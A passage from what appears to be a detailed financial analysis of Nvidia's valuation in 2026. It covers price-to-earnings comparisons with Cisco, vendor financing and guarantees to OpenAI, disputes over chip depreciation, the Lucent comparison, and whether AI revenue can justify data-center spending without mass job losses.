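Conversely, at 36 times profit, Nvidia's ratio in March, Cisco would have been worth less than $100 billion, more than 80% below its peak. Most of Cisco's near-90% fall could therefore have happened without any bad news about its business, just because investors stopped paying 200 times profit. Nvidia's shareholders are much less exposed to this kind of loss, and their main risk is that profits fall.

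Thoelcke (2026), in *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*, points out that Cisco never again became the world's most valuable company, a title Nvidia had also lost by mid-November. This is a rather weak warning, because shareholders can do well without owning the world's largest company.

### Who makes the case, and why

Randy Hare, who directs equity research at Huntington Bank, gave Bloomberg the simplest version of this argument in July. "Stocks follow earnings," he said, and he expected the shares to resume their climb within months. They did, and reached their record in October, but by late November they were far below the July price.

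Michael Bailey, research director at the investment firm Fulton Breakefield Broenniman, thought investors had simply moved on to companies they had expected less from, such as the memory-chip maker Micron. He noted that Nvidia's ratio had shrunk and recovered quickly in the past. Each recovery, however, came while spending on AI was still growing.

In November, Phillips, the investor who disputed Galloway's June forecast, calculated how much Nvidia's profit would have to grow for a buyer at $125.53 a share to earn 10% a year until 2031, if the shares then traded at 20 times profit. His answer was 7.9% in total over five years. Ignoring dividends and share buybacks, profit per share would have to grow about 20%, from $8.39 to $10.11. Both growth figures are modest, and four quarters like the one that ended in October would produce $10.72 a share. Nvidia would therefore have to do little more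 than maintain its current rate of profit, though Phillips's calculation assumes that investors will pay a higher multiple of profit in 2031 than they did in November 2026.

Orders are another reason for confidence. Kress added to Huang's $1 trillion forecast from March by telling investors in November that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. These agreements are weaker evidence than they sound, because they are mainly Nvidia's own promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of a company filing, puts those promises at $390 billion. They reflect what Nvidia expects to sell, which customers haven't necessarily promised to buy.

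New generations of chips give customers a reason to keep buying, as technology analyst Zeus Kerravala stressed in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). The large cloud companies got Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. An improved version, Vera Rubin Ultra, should follow in 2027, and another generation, Feynman, in 2028.

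The new systems also bring Nvidia more money from each data center. Duprey puts Nvidia's revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity with Vera Rubin, compared with $25 billion with Blackwell. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Nvidia could therefore sell 60% more without any increase in construction, which partly answers Roach's doubt that all the planned data centers will be built. However, customers would have to pay the extra 60% and then earn it back.

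Nvidia's share buybacks are large, but they have added very little to its growth in earnings per share. When a company buys its own shares and cancels them, each remaining share receives more of the profit. In the year to October, Nvidia's earnings per share rose 108%, only slightly more than its net income, which rose 105%. In September the board authorized another $150 billion of purchases, which left $227.3 billion available at the end of October, enough to buy about 7% of the company at the December 4 price. (Duprey's figure of $99 billion is out of date.) Buybacks would help more if profits stopped growing and the shares stayed cheap, as long as Nvidia still had the cash.

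Most professional analysts share the optimists' view. In early November, Duprey counted 59 out of 62 who recommended buying, with an average target price of $327. Bloomberg had found a similar majority in July, with a target of $302, so the typical analyst became more optimistic while the share price fell. But in December, IT-Times' *Verschiebung des Berichts* (2026) reported that a well-known Wall Street analyst had drastically cut their target.

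An optimist can be right about Nvidia's profits and still lose money. In late 2025, *Nvidia Stock Correction Tests AI Market Euphoria After $800B Value Erased* estimated a fair value of about $392 a share. It multiplied the profit it expected, an implied $7 a share, by 56, which it called Nvidia's historical price-to-earnings ratio. Nvidia has since earned more than $7 a share, but in early December investors were paying only about 16 times profit, so the shares cost barely a third of $392.

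### The peak-profits objection

The main objection is that a low price-to-earnings ratio is normal when profits are near a peak. In industries whose sales rise and fall in cycles, investors know that a very good year won't last, so they pay less for each dollar of that year's profit. Shares in such companies often look cheapest just before profits collapse and most expensive at the bottom of the cycle, when profits are so small that the ratio is high.

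Chipmaking is one of these industries. In the summer of 2018 Micron traded at about five times its yearly profit, and that profit fell by more than half the following year. Phillips compared Nvidia with seven other large technology companies in November 2026, and only Micron had a lower ratio of share price to forecast profit. Nvidia's own profit also fell, from $9.8 billion to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2023, when demand for its gaming chips dropped.

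A ratio based on forecast profit doesn't avoid the problem, because the forecasts may be wrong. In early November, when Nvidia traded at about 13 times forecast profit, Duprey calculated how lower forecasts would change the ratio. If expected profit fell by 30% and the share price stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 18. A 40% fall would raise it to about 21, roughly the S&P 500's ratio in July.

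Optimists reply that this cycle is nowhere near its peak. Demand exceeds supply, and over the 90 days to early November, analysts raised their average estimate of fiscal 2028 profit from $12.81 to $15.91 a share. Even the lowest estimate, $12.85, was about 50% more than Nvidia earned per share over the past year.

This part of the reply is weak because orders and forecasts usually look excellent at a peak. Customers who fear a shortage order early and sometimes order more than they need. In late 2000 Cisco's managers still expected sales to grow by more than 50% in the fiscal year, but within six months quarterly sales had fallen by about 30%. Analysts rely heavily on what managers tell them, so their estimates add little independent evidence about when demand will fall.

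A better reply is that the share price already allows for a severe fall in profits. For $136.81 to be 20 times Nvidia's forecast profit, that profit would have to be about $6.80 a share, roughly 55% less than analysts expected in late November and less than Nvidia has earned over the past year. An investor who bought in December could be badly wrong about growth and still hold a share priced like an ordinary large company. This was not true in March, when Nvidia's forecast ratio was about level with that of the S&P 500. But investors might not pay an ordinary ratio for a company whose profits had just halved and might fall further.

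Investors also have reasons to question the reported profits. Phillips thought the shares were cheap, but he warned that a price-earnings ratio is only as reliable as the earnings used to calculate it. He cited a Reuters report that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, were examining Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia normally files its full quarterly report on the day it announces results, but on November 17 it delayed the filing for some weeks. Neither fact shows that the profits are wrong, but outsiders have less detail than usual for checking them until the full report appears.

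### Competition from other chips

Even if AI spending holds up, Nvidia could lose some of it to other chips. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges $4 for every $1 its products cost to make, so its largest customers have a strong reason to find alternatives. Alphabet and Amazon already use AI chips they designed themselves. Broadcom helps companies develop custom chips, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. According to the late 2025 article with the $392 valuation, AMD was narrowing the performance gap with its MI400 series.

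In July, Bloomberg described this competition as a major factor holding back Nvidia's share price, but reported that Nvidia's market share had barely suffered. At the end of 2025 the company had 97% of the market for server GPUs, up from 95% a year earlier. This is good evidence that AMD and Intel had not yet taken much business, but the figures exclude Alphabet's and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs.

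Kerravala has long argued that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain around its processors. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to another chip takes time and money. A company such as Alphabet can do this for its own models, but businesses that rent its computers may still want Nvidia chips. Alphabet's Google Cloud was among the first to run Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia has also started to offer its networking technology for use with other companies' custom chips, so it can earn money even from data centers that use other processors.

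Competition may lower Nvidia's prices before it reduces its market share. A customer with its own chip can demand a discount from Nvidia even if it never switches. The lower margin Nvidia expects in January could be an early sign of this, although Blackwood points to a simpler explanation, that complete systems combine processors with memory, networking and other parts whose costs differ.

Nvidia appears to be relying less on the large cloud companies. In the October quarter, it sold them $60.1 billion of data center products and sold other customers $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Sales to the other customers had almost tripled in a year. Sales to the large cloud companies had risen by about 70%, but their share of data center revenue had dropped from nearly 70% to 56%. Custom chips may explain some of the difference in growth. Having more customers makes Nvidia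 less vulnerable if a few of them switch to their own designs. But many of the newer buyers, including specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rely heavily on borrowed money to buy chips.

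## The case that Nvidia's sales depend on fragile financing

Some newer buyers can borrow only because Nvidia supports them. It invests in companies that buy its chips, guarantees rent on their data centers, and promises to pay for computing capacity that they can't rent to anyone else. This is vendor financing, in which a seller uses loans, investments or guarantees to help customers buy its products. Carmakers do this routinely, but some critics think Nvidia's sales now depend on it so heavily that the shares could crash whatever AI does to jobs. They accept that Nvidia's profits are real, but expect them to shrink quickly if lenders lose faith in its weaker customers.

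### Who holds this view

In late 2025 Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities was the only Wall Street analyst telling clients to sell Nvidia. "Nvidia is buying demand here," he said (Tully, 2025, *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*). Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer at Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, worries more about the debts of Nvidia's customers than about Nvidia's own. She thinks the companies Nvidia funds are getting weaker, and that its support lets them borrow more than they otherwise could.

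Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that Nvidia's large cloud customers were overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips would last longer than they will.

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, goes furthest. He discussed Nvidia a week after Huang resigned, in *Nvidia's Crisis Could Herald an AI Collapse* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The episode's notes describe a "circular investing ring" in the technology industry. Zitron cited a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Huang had feared Nvidia couldn't keep up with its financial commitments. If the article is right, Huang's fear is stronger evidence than any outsider's, because he knew the contracts.

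### Following the money through one deal

The clearest example of how the money circulates is a plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia would buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares in stages, while OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centers for about $500 billion. Using Tully's figures, one stage would work like this:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for shares.
2. OpenAI raises another $40 billion, probably borrowing most of it.
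3. OpenAI spends the $50 billion on a gigawatt of data centers. About $30 billion of this goes to Nvidia for chips.
4. Nvidia reports $30 billion of revenue.
5. OpenAI runs its models on the chips and tries to earn enough from its own customers to repay its lenders.

At a gross margin of 75%, chips that sell for $30 billion cost Nvidia $7.5 billion to make. Nvidia also pays $10 billion for the OpenAI shares, so it comes out $12.5 billion ahead before tax and overheads, even if the shares turn out to be worthless.

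The lenders take most of the risk. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, it doesn't have to repay Nvidia, which is a shareholder, but it still owes its lenders up to $40 billion. At 8%, slightly less than CoreWeave paid to finance one of its contracts with OpenAI, the interest alone would be $3.2 billion a year. If OpenAI stopped paying, lenders with a claim on the chips could seize and sell them. Nvidia would owe nothing, but its stake would lose value, the next stage would probably not happen, and its new chips would have to compete with the lenders' used ones.

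The two companies still hadn't signed this agreement in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but Nvidia has kept investing. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said the company had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs. The financing can also be less direct. In one deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers (Fortune, 2025).

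In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue. Even if all of that money had immediately returned as chip orders, 76% of Nvidia's revenue would have come from other sources. But more than 24% of sales could depend on Nvidia's help, since in the OpenAI example $10 billion of investment leads to $30 billion of sales.

### From shareholder to guarantor

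When Tully wrote in November 2025, Nvidia had not offered to guarantee OpenAI's debts. In August 2026, it announced that it would guarantee part of what OpenAI owed under a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio (Nvidia, 2026). A developer called SB Energy would build and own the campus. Nvidia would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already held shares. In return, the campus would use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

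Nvidia (2026) set out the terms in its quarterly filing for the period to July 26. The guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts and are capped at $105 billion. They take effect in nine phases as buildings enter service, starting in fiscal 2029. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and the amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia will stay exposed for as long as OpenAI remains a risky borrower.

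If its revenue fell short, OpenAI would still owe SB Energy rent and power payments under this arrangement. Nvidia would have to cover defined portions of those payments, and SB Energy and its lenders would bear the rest until they found another tenant. The guarantees don't cover the chips, which OpenAI has to finance separately.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment at the site could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72%, one generation would produce $108 billion to $144 billion of gross profit, more than Nvidia's maximum liability under the guarantees. Nvidia rejects the label "circular financing" because "OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI will pay it, but partly with money from investors, including Nvidia.

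Nvidia also argues that it could offer the space to another tenant if OpenAI left. This is a good answer if OpenAI loses its customers to a rival such as Anthropic, which would then need more computing. But if demand for AI disappoints generally, a new tenant would be harder to find because the other candidates would be cutting back too.

Investors reacted badly to the deal both before and after it was final. After reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion, the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose from 0.40% of the amount insured to 0.82%, and the company lost about $250 billion in market value, according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial quoted in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). The final figure was smaller, which the headline of *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong,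 2026) linked to concerns about artificial demand. Birmingham likewise thought the market saw the smaller figure as a sign of less demand, not less risk. But 0.82% is still a low price for this insurance, so few bondholders can have expected Nvidia to default.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has delayed its full report for the October quarter, so only two of the amounts below are from October. The others are from the July filing.

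| Promise or holding | Amount | What it commits Nvidia to |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | $390 billion (October) | Buying parts and production, though it can cancel or change some agreements |
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion (October) | Paying if customers default |
| Capacity at smaller cloud companies | $36 billion (July) | Paying for computing that nobody else rents |
| Data center leases meant for others | $20 billion (July) | Paying the rent if nobody takes over the lease |
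| Further investments in companies | $25 billion (July) | Buying the shares if certain conditions are met |
| Shares already owned | $99 billion (July) | Nothing more, but they can lose value |

The supply commitments are the largest item and have grown fastest. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and secwatch.observer reported $390 billion for October. Of the July total, $267 billion was due by January 2029. At a 72% gross margin, $390 billion of parts and manufacturing would support about $1.4 trillion of sales, so Nvidia is preparing for roughly two years of sales at the level it forecasts for fiscal 2028.

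If those sales don't arrive, Nvidia can cancel, delay or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay for the changes. It has misjudged demand before. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and orders of the H20, a chip it made for China. A similar mistake on today's commitments could cost many times more.

Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), and the $118 billion is the most it could owe as projects are completed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that Kress said in November the OpenAI guarantee would take effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way. This protects Nvidia from having to pay for a campus that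 is never built, but not from having to pay if OpenAI fails after moving in.

The $36 billion for smaller cloud companies is a commitment to pay for part of their data center capacity for about six years. Banks usually want a long-term tenant before they finance a data center, and a young company may not have one. Nvidia's commitment gives lenders a minimum income to count on. If the cloud company finds other tenants at better prices, the commitment shrinks and Nvidia can receive a share of the rent. Otherwise, Nvidia ends up renting its own chips. Kress correctly says "We're not making loans", but Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, compared an earlier agreement with CoreWeave to "cosigning on a loan". In that agreement, Nvidia promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

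Sridharan and Raghavendra object in *The Guarantor of Last Resort* that Nvidia is now investor, guarantor, exclusive supplier and customer of last resort. If AI companies run short of money, Nvidia's sales fall, its shares in those companies lose value and its guarantees fall due at the same time, while it still has parts to pay for.

Gains on shares in other companies made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the six months to July. Kress told investors that the nearly $50 billion put into AI labs was a small fraction of expected free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and buying equipment) over the same period. This is hard to reconcile with the filing, unless she meant a much longer period. In the six months to July, Nvidia's free cash flow was about $70 billion, and it spent 60% of that amount on shares in other companies, though not all of them were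 AI labs.

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Most of that is for parts that Nvidia expects to turn into chips and sell, and the guarantees may never cost it anything, so the total is not equivalent to debt.

Nvidia is also waiting longer to be paid. The average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture investor who thinks Nvidia was helping to fund buyers outside the largest cloud companies. Nvidia says it gave the longer terms to customers with strong credit ratings who had placed very large orders. Those ratings make default less likely, but Nvidia still books the profit well before the cash arrives. In the six months to July, it reported $118.0 billion of profit and took in $74.4 billion of cash from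 its operations. Unpaid customer bills, gains on shares and a growing stock of parts and chips explain most of the gap.

### How much depends on a few buyers

In the July quarter, one direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue, and over the first half of the fiscal year three customers together accounted for 44%. In the July quarter a year earlier, two customers accounted for 39%, so dependence on the largest customers seems to have eased. These figures can misstate Nvidia's dependence on individual cloud companies, because a direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for several of them, and a cloud company may buy through several manufacturers. The money customers owe Nvidia is more concentrated than its revenue, with five customers owing 70% of it.

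Kress answers the worry about concentration by pointing to Nvidia's growing sales beyond the largest cloud companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Nvidia attributes part of that growth to large cloud companies renting from smaller ones. If Microsoft needs less computing, it can both buy fewer chips and stop renting from CoreWeave.

OpenAI's importance to Nvidia is harder to see because OpenAI rents much of its computing from other companies. Nvidia states in its filing that one "AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's spending can appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, which have all had large contracts with OpenAI.

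In August, Kress said that AI labs relying on Nvidia's financial support would bring in roughly a quarter of its business the following year. That would be about $185 billion on Nvidia's current forecast for fiscal 2028. She said the rest would come from customers that have strong credit ratings or are backed by a company that does.

### The dispute over how long AI chips last

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip. The yearly cost is called depreciation. If the company expects to use the chip for longer, the yearly cost is lower and its reported profit is higher.

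Suppose a cloud company buys $12 billion of chips and rents them out for $6 billion a year:

| Per year | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Power, staff and interest | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Profit before tax | $1.5 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion |

The choice of lifespan turns a profit into a loss without changing the company's cash. The total cash the chips bring in depends on how long they actually keep earning. After paying for power, staff and interest, this company has $3.5 billion a year left to recover the purchase price. That adds up to $10.5 billion over three years, which is less than the chips cost, and $21 billion over six.

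Burry believes the useful life of computing equipment is closer to two or three years, the time between major new products, than to the five or six years many companies assume. In November 2025 he estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies disagree with each other about lifespan. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half.

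The sums are large enough to matter even to these companies. Kress expects the five largest cloud companies' capital spending to total nearly $800 billion in 2026. If half of that went on chips and servers, those purchases would add about $67 billion a year to depreciation if written off over six years, or $133 billion a year if written off over three.

Nvidia's reply is that its older Hopper and Ampere chips remain in full use, as it reported on its November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary. Ampere dates from 2020, so three years looks too short for a chip's physical life. Rental prices also support Nvidia's argument. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* takes high GPU rental prices as a sign that computing is still scarce.

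But old chips may look more valuable now than they will later, because customers will rent almost anything when computing is scarce. Once supply catches up, rents on the oldest chips are likely to fall first. One reason is that newer chips may do much more work with the same power. Kress said in August that Vera Rubin could do 30 times as much work per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, then still Nvidia's main product. If even part of that gain holds up in ordinary use, data center operators with a fixed power supply will be tempted to replace their older chips early.

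Nvidia has a growing financial interest in how well its equipment holds its value. Its support for the Ohio campus includes a promise about the site's residual value (what it is worth at the end of an agreed period). It is also working with investment firms including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and it may offer limited residual-value support for some of those projects. Faster obsolescence benefits Nvidia by making customers buy again, but it is less attractive when Nvidia has promised lenders that the old equipment will keep some of its value.

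### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telephone and internet equipment that lent heavily to their customers around 2000. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to businesses. Winstar used the money to buy equipment and services from Lucent, which counted the purchases as sales. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent's shares lost about 99% of their value between late 1999 and 2002. Nortel's fell about as far, and the company went bankrupt in 2009.

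Relative to revenue, Nvidia's guarantees are about as large as Lucent's customer financing was in 2000. Lucent had then promised about $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees, roughly 24% of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is about 28% of the revenue it expects in fiscal 2027, not counting its stakes in customers.

However, Nvidia can afford losses far better than Lucent could. Lucent's promises were several times its yearly profit, while Nvidia earned more than $118 billion in the two quarters to October. Nvidia's guarantees also take effect gradually over several years, and most of its direct support so far has been share purchases, which can't default as loans can.

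Tully, who is otherwise sympathetic to the critics, also says that Nvidia's customers, unlike Lucent's and Nortel's, are not piling up equipment they don't use. Kress says that cloud companies are using all the Nvidia computing they have. This is probably the best defense of Nvidia, since customers who need a product will keep looking for ways to pay for it. But the defense is weaker because some of the demand exists only while investors cover the losses of AI labs that sell their services for less than they spend.

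Bad loans contributed less to Lucent's collapse than a broad drop in orders. Telephone companies of all kinds, including financially sound ones, stopped buying, and Lucent's yearly revenue fell by more than half in two years. Nvidia would probably have to suffer a similar drop in sales for its shares to fall 70%. Paying out the full $118 billion would cost it less than 4% of its market value in early December. If the AI labs that need Nvidia's support bought nothing in fiscal 2028, but its forecast were otherwise right, it would still sell about $555 billion of products, compared with the roughly $424 billion it expects this year.

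The critics can be right about a crash only if trouble at the AI labs spreads to the large cloud companies. This could happen because those companies are building partly for the labs. Kress cited more than $2 trillion of orders at cloud companies as evidence of demand, but by late 2025 OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, including $300 billion with Oracle. OpenAI's revenue has fallen short of its plans. If it can't pay for what it has ordered, Oracle and others will need fewer chips, even if their own credit is good.

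## Whether AI can earn enough without mass job losses

The loans, leases and guarantees behind Nvidia's sales are safe if the final customers pay enough for AI. Galloway believes they will do so only if AI replaces workers on a vast scale. Whether he is right depends on how much AI has to earn and how much of that has to come from wages.

### Capital spending and AI revenue in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent $210 billion of it in the September quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A broader estimate by the data firm FactSet, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments, is near $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

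What customers pay for AI is much harder to add up, because the cloud companies mix it with ordinary storage and computing in their accounts. The nearest published figures are these:

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Nearest revenue figure, annualised | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $184 billion (all cloud services) | 39% in a year |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | More than $120 billion (all cloud services) | More than doubled in a year |
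| Microsoft | $170 billion | $133 billion (Azure, its cloud platform) | 48% in a year |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | None; it uses AI mainly in its own apps | – |
| Anthropic | – | $68 billion | 47% in a quarter |
| OpenAI | – | $50 billion | None in two months |

Amazon's cloud figure comes from Amazon (2026). *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Microsoft disclosed Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time in October. Google Cloud took in about $15 billion in the September quarter of 2025, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that it took in more than double that a year later. Anthropic's figure is four times its September-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) took from the company's share prospectus.

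The two AI labs therefore bring in about $118 billion a year. A rough estimate of the cloud companies' AI revenue is their revenue growth over the past year, about $155 billion a year, since AI probably explains most of that growth. The total is about $275 billion a year.

But this total counts some money twice. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). At that rate, about $40 billion a year appears first as OpenAI's revenue (or its investors' money) and then as Microsoft's revenue. The labs pay Amazon and Alphabet too. The method also leaves out any AI services the cloud companies were already selling a year ago, which would make the total too low. A fair guess is that customers now pay $200 billion to $250 billion a year for AI, about 30% of what the four companies are spending.

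That comparison is a little harsh. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. Chips also last several years. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as putting about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centers, which last longer. If all four companies divided their money that way, and the buildings lasted 20 years on average, one year's spending would add about $90 billion to yearly depreciation. Present AI revenue could cover that, with something left for power and staff. But after six years of such spending, depreciation on servers alone would reach about $475 billion a year, which present AI revenue couldn't cover.

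The companies also intend to spend more, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The four companies' free cash flow over the past 12 months has already fallen by 70%, to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. Russ Mould, investment director at the stockbroker AJ Bell, thinks investors fear that spending is "not in line with the returns it can currently generate", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

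Revenue is also growing quickly. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow 40% in each of the next two years, which would nearly double it to $360 billion. If Azure and Google Cloud grew as fast, the three would add about $420 billion a year. So Galloway's $1 trillion over two years is high but not absurd.

### OpenAI's missed target

On December 4 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. Those figures imply a forecast of about $62 billion. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

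Two months of flat revenue matter because growth had been so fast. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI's revenue rose 50% between the second and third quarters, and then customers stopped increasing their spending. The company calculates annualised revenue by combining current subscriptions with projected use of its products, so the $50 billion is partly a forecast. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter. Forlini adds that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so at this rate it would last nearly three years.

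Customers who are disappointed with OpenAI can buy from its competitors, so the shortfall does not prove that demand for AI is falling. Forlini reports that Anthropic has won many business customers and that Google's newest model is gaining market share.

Anthropic is also close to breaking even. Its operating loss for the September quarter was $567 million, after $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. So at least one large lab can sell AI for roughly what it costs to develop and run. Its revenue growth is slowing, though, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Four more quarters at 47% would take Anthropic's revenue to about $320 billion a year. If the growth rate halved each quarter instead, revenue would reach only about $100 billion a year. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, which will be much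 easier to afford with the higher revenue.

OpenAI's trouble does count against AI share prices in another way, because suppliers have to compete on price when customers can switch between them this easily. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, reducing its growth by roughly a tenth.

### How much revenue would be enough

Galloway's $1 trillion is at the low end of current estimates. According to Bloomberg's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), the consulting firm Bain calculated in September that AI companies would need $6 trillion in yearly revenue by 2031 to justify their data centers, and that infrastructure spending could reach $1.5 trillion a year by then. A Columbia Business School model described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) estimates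 that American data centers built by 2032 would alone need $3.55 trillion a year, even after allowing for some cancelled projects.

Bain's figure is the revenue needed, not a forecast. *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026) reports that Bain could trace only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of it to uses that exist today. At least $4.2 trillion would have to come from new products, robots, autonomous systems and the like. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which thinks data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 and will get no more than $3.6 trillion.

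All these calculations assume that companies build what they now plan to. If revenue disappoints, Alphabet can build fewer data centers, and it will then need less revenue to justify them. Alphabet could therefore avoid the choice Galloway describes, but Nvidia would lose the chip sales for those data centers.

### From revenue to lost wages

If AI companies need an extra $1 trillion in yearly revenue, all from customers who use AI to save on wages, and they capture a third of those savings, customers would have to save $3 trillion a year in wages ($1 trillion divided by one third). US employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so AI would have to save them almost a quarter of the total.

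The answer depends heavily on s:

| Share of savings that sellers capture | Wages saved each year | Part of the US wage bill | Jobs at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1 trillion | 8% | 10 million |
| One half | $2 trillion | 15% | 20 million |
| One third | $3 trillion | 23% | 30 million |
| One quarter | $4 trillion | 31% | 40 million |
| One tenth | $10 trillion | 77% | 100 million |

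Galloway's estimate of 10 million lost jobs corresponds to the top row, where sellers capture all of the savings. Any realistic share is smaller and would require more lost jobs, which makes his argument stronger. In June he counted 75 million American workers as exposed to AI. At $100,000 each, they earn $7.5 trillion, so if sellers captured less than about 13% of the savings, even replacing all of them would bring in less than $1 trillion.

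Nobody knows what s will be. A company with the only good model could charge most of what a replaced worker used to earn, while competition among five companies with equally good models would push the price down towards the cost of computing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to customers. But he measured only profit beyond a normal return, and s includes all revenue, so s could be many times higher.

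At a one-third share, Columbia's $3.55 trillion would require savings equal to about 80% of the US wage bill, and Bain's $6 trillion would require more than all of it. Figures that large are no longer much use for estimating unemployment, but they show that American wages can't pay for everything the industry plans to build.

*AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) reports an analysis that equates $2.5 trillion of revenue with 250 million jobs at $100,000 each, more than the 159 million on US payrolls. The correct figure is 25 million, or about 16% of US payroll jobs, which is still alarming.

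### Revenue that does not come from wages

Advertising is the most obvious source that Galloway leaves out, and it is less promising than it looked a year ago. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the September quarter, down from 17% the quarter before, and Chittum reports fears that AI is taking business from search. Amazon's advertising also grew 12%, less than analysts had expected, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives the same figure for its search advertising. These businesses are healthy, but their growth doesn't suggest that AI has transformed them. OpenAI says its advertising is "scaling rapidly" but gives no figure.

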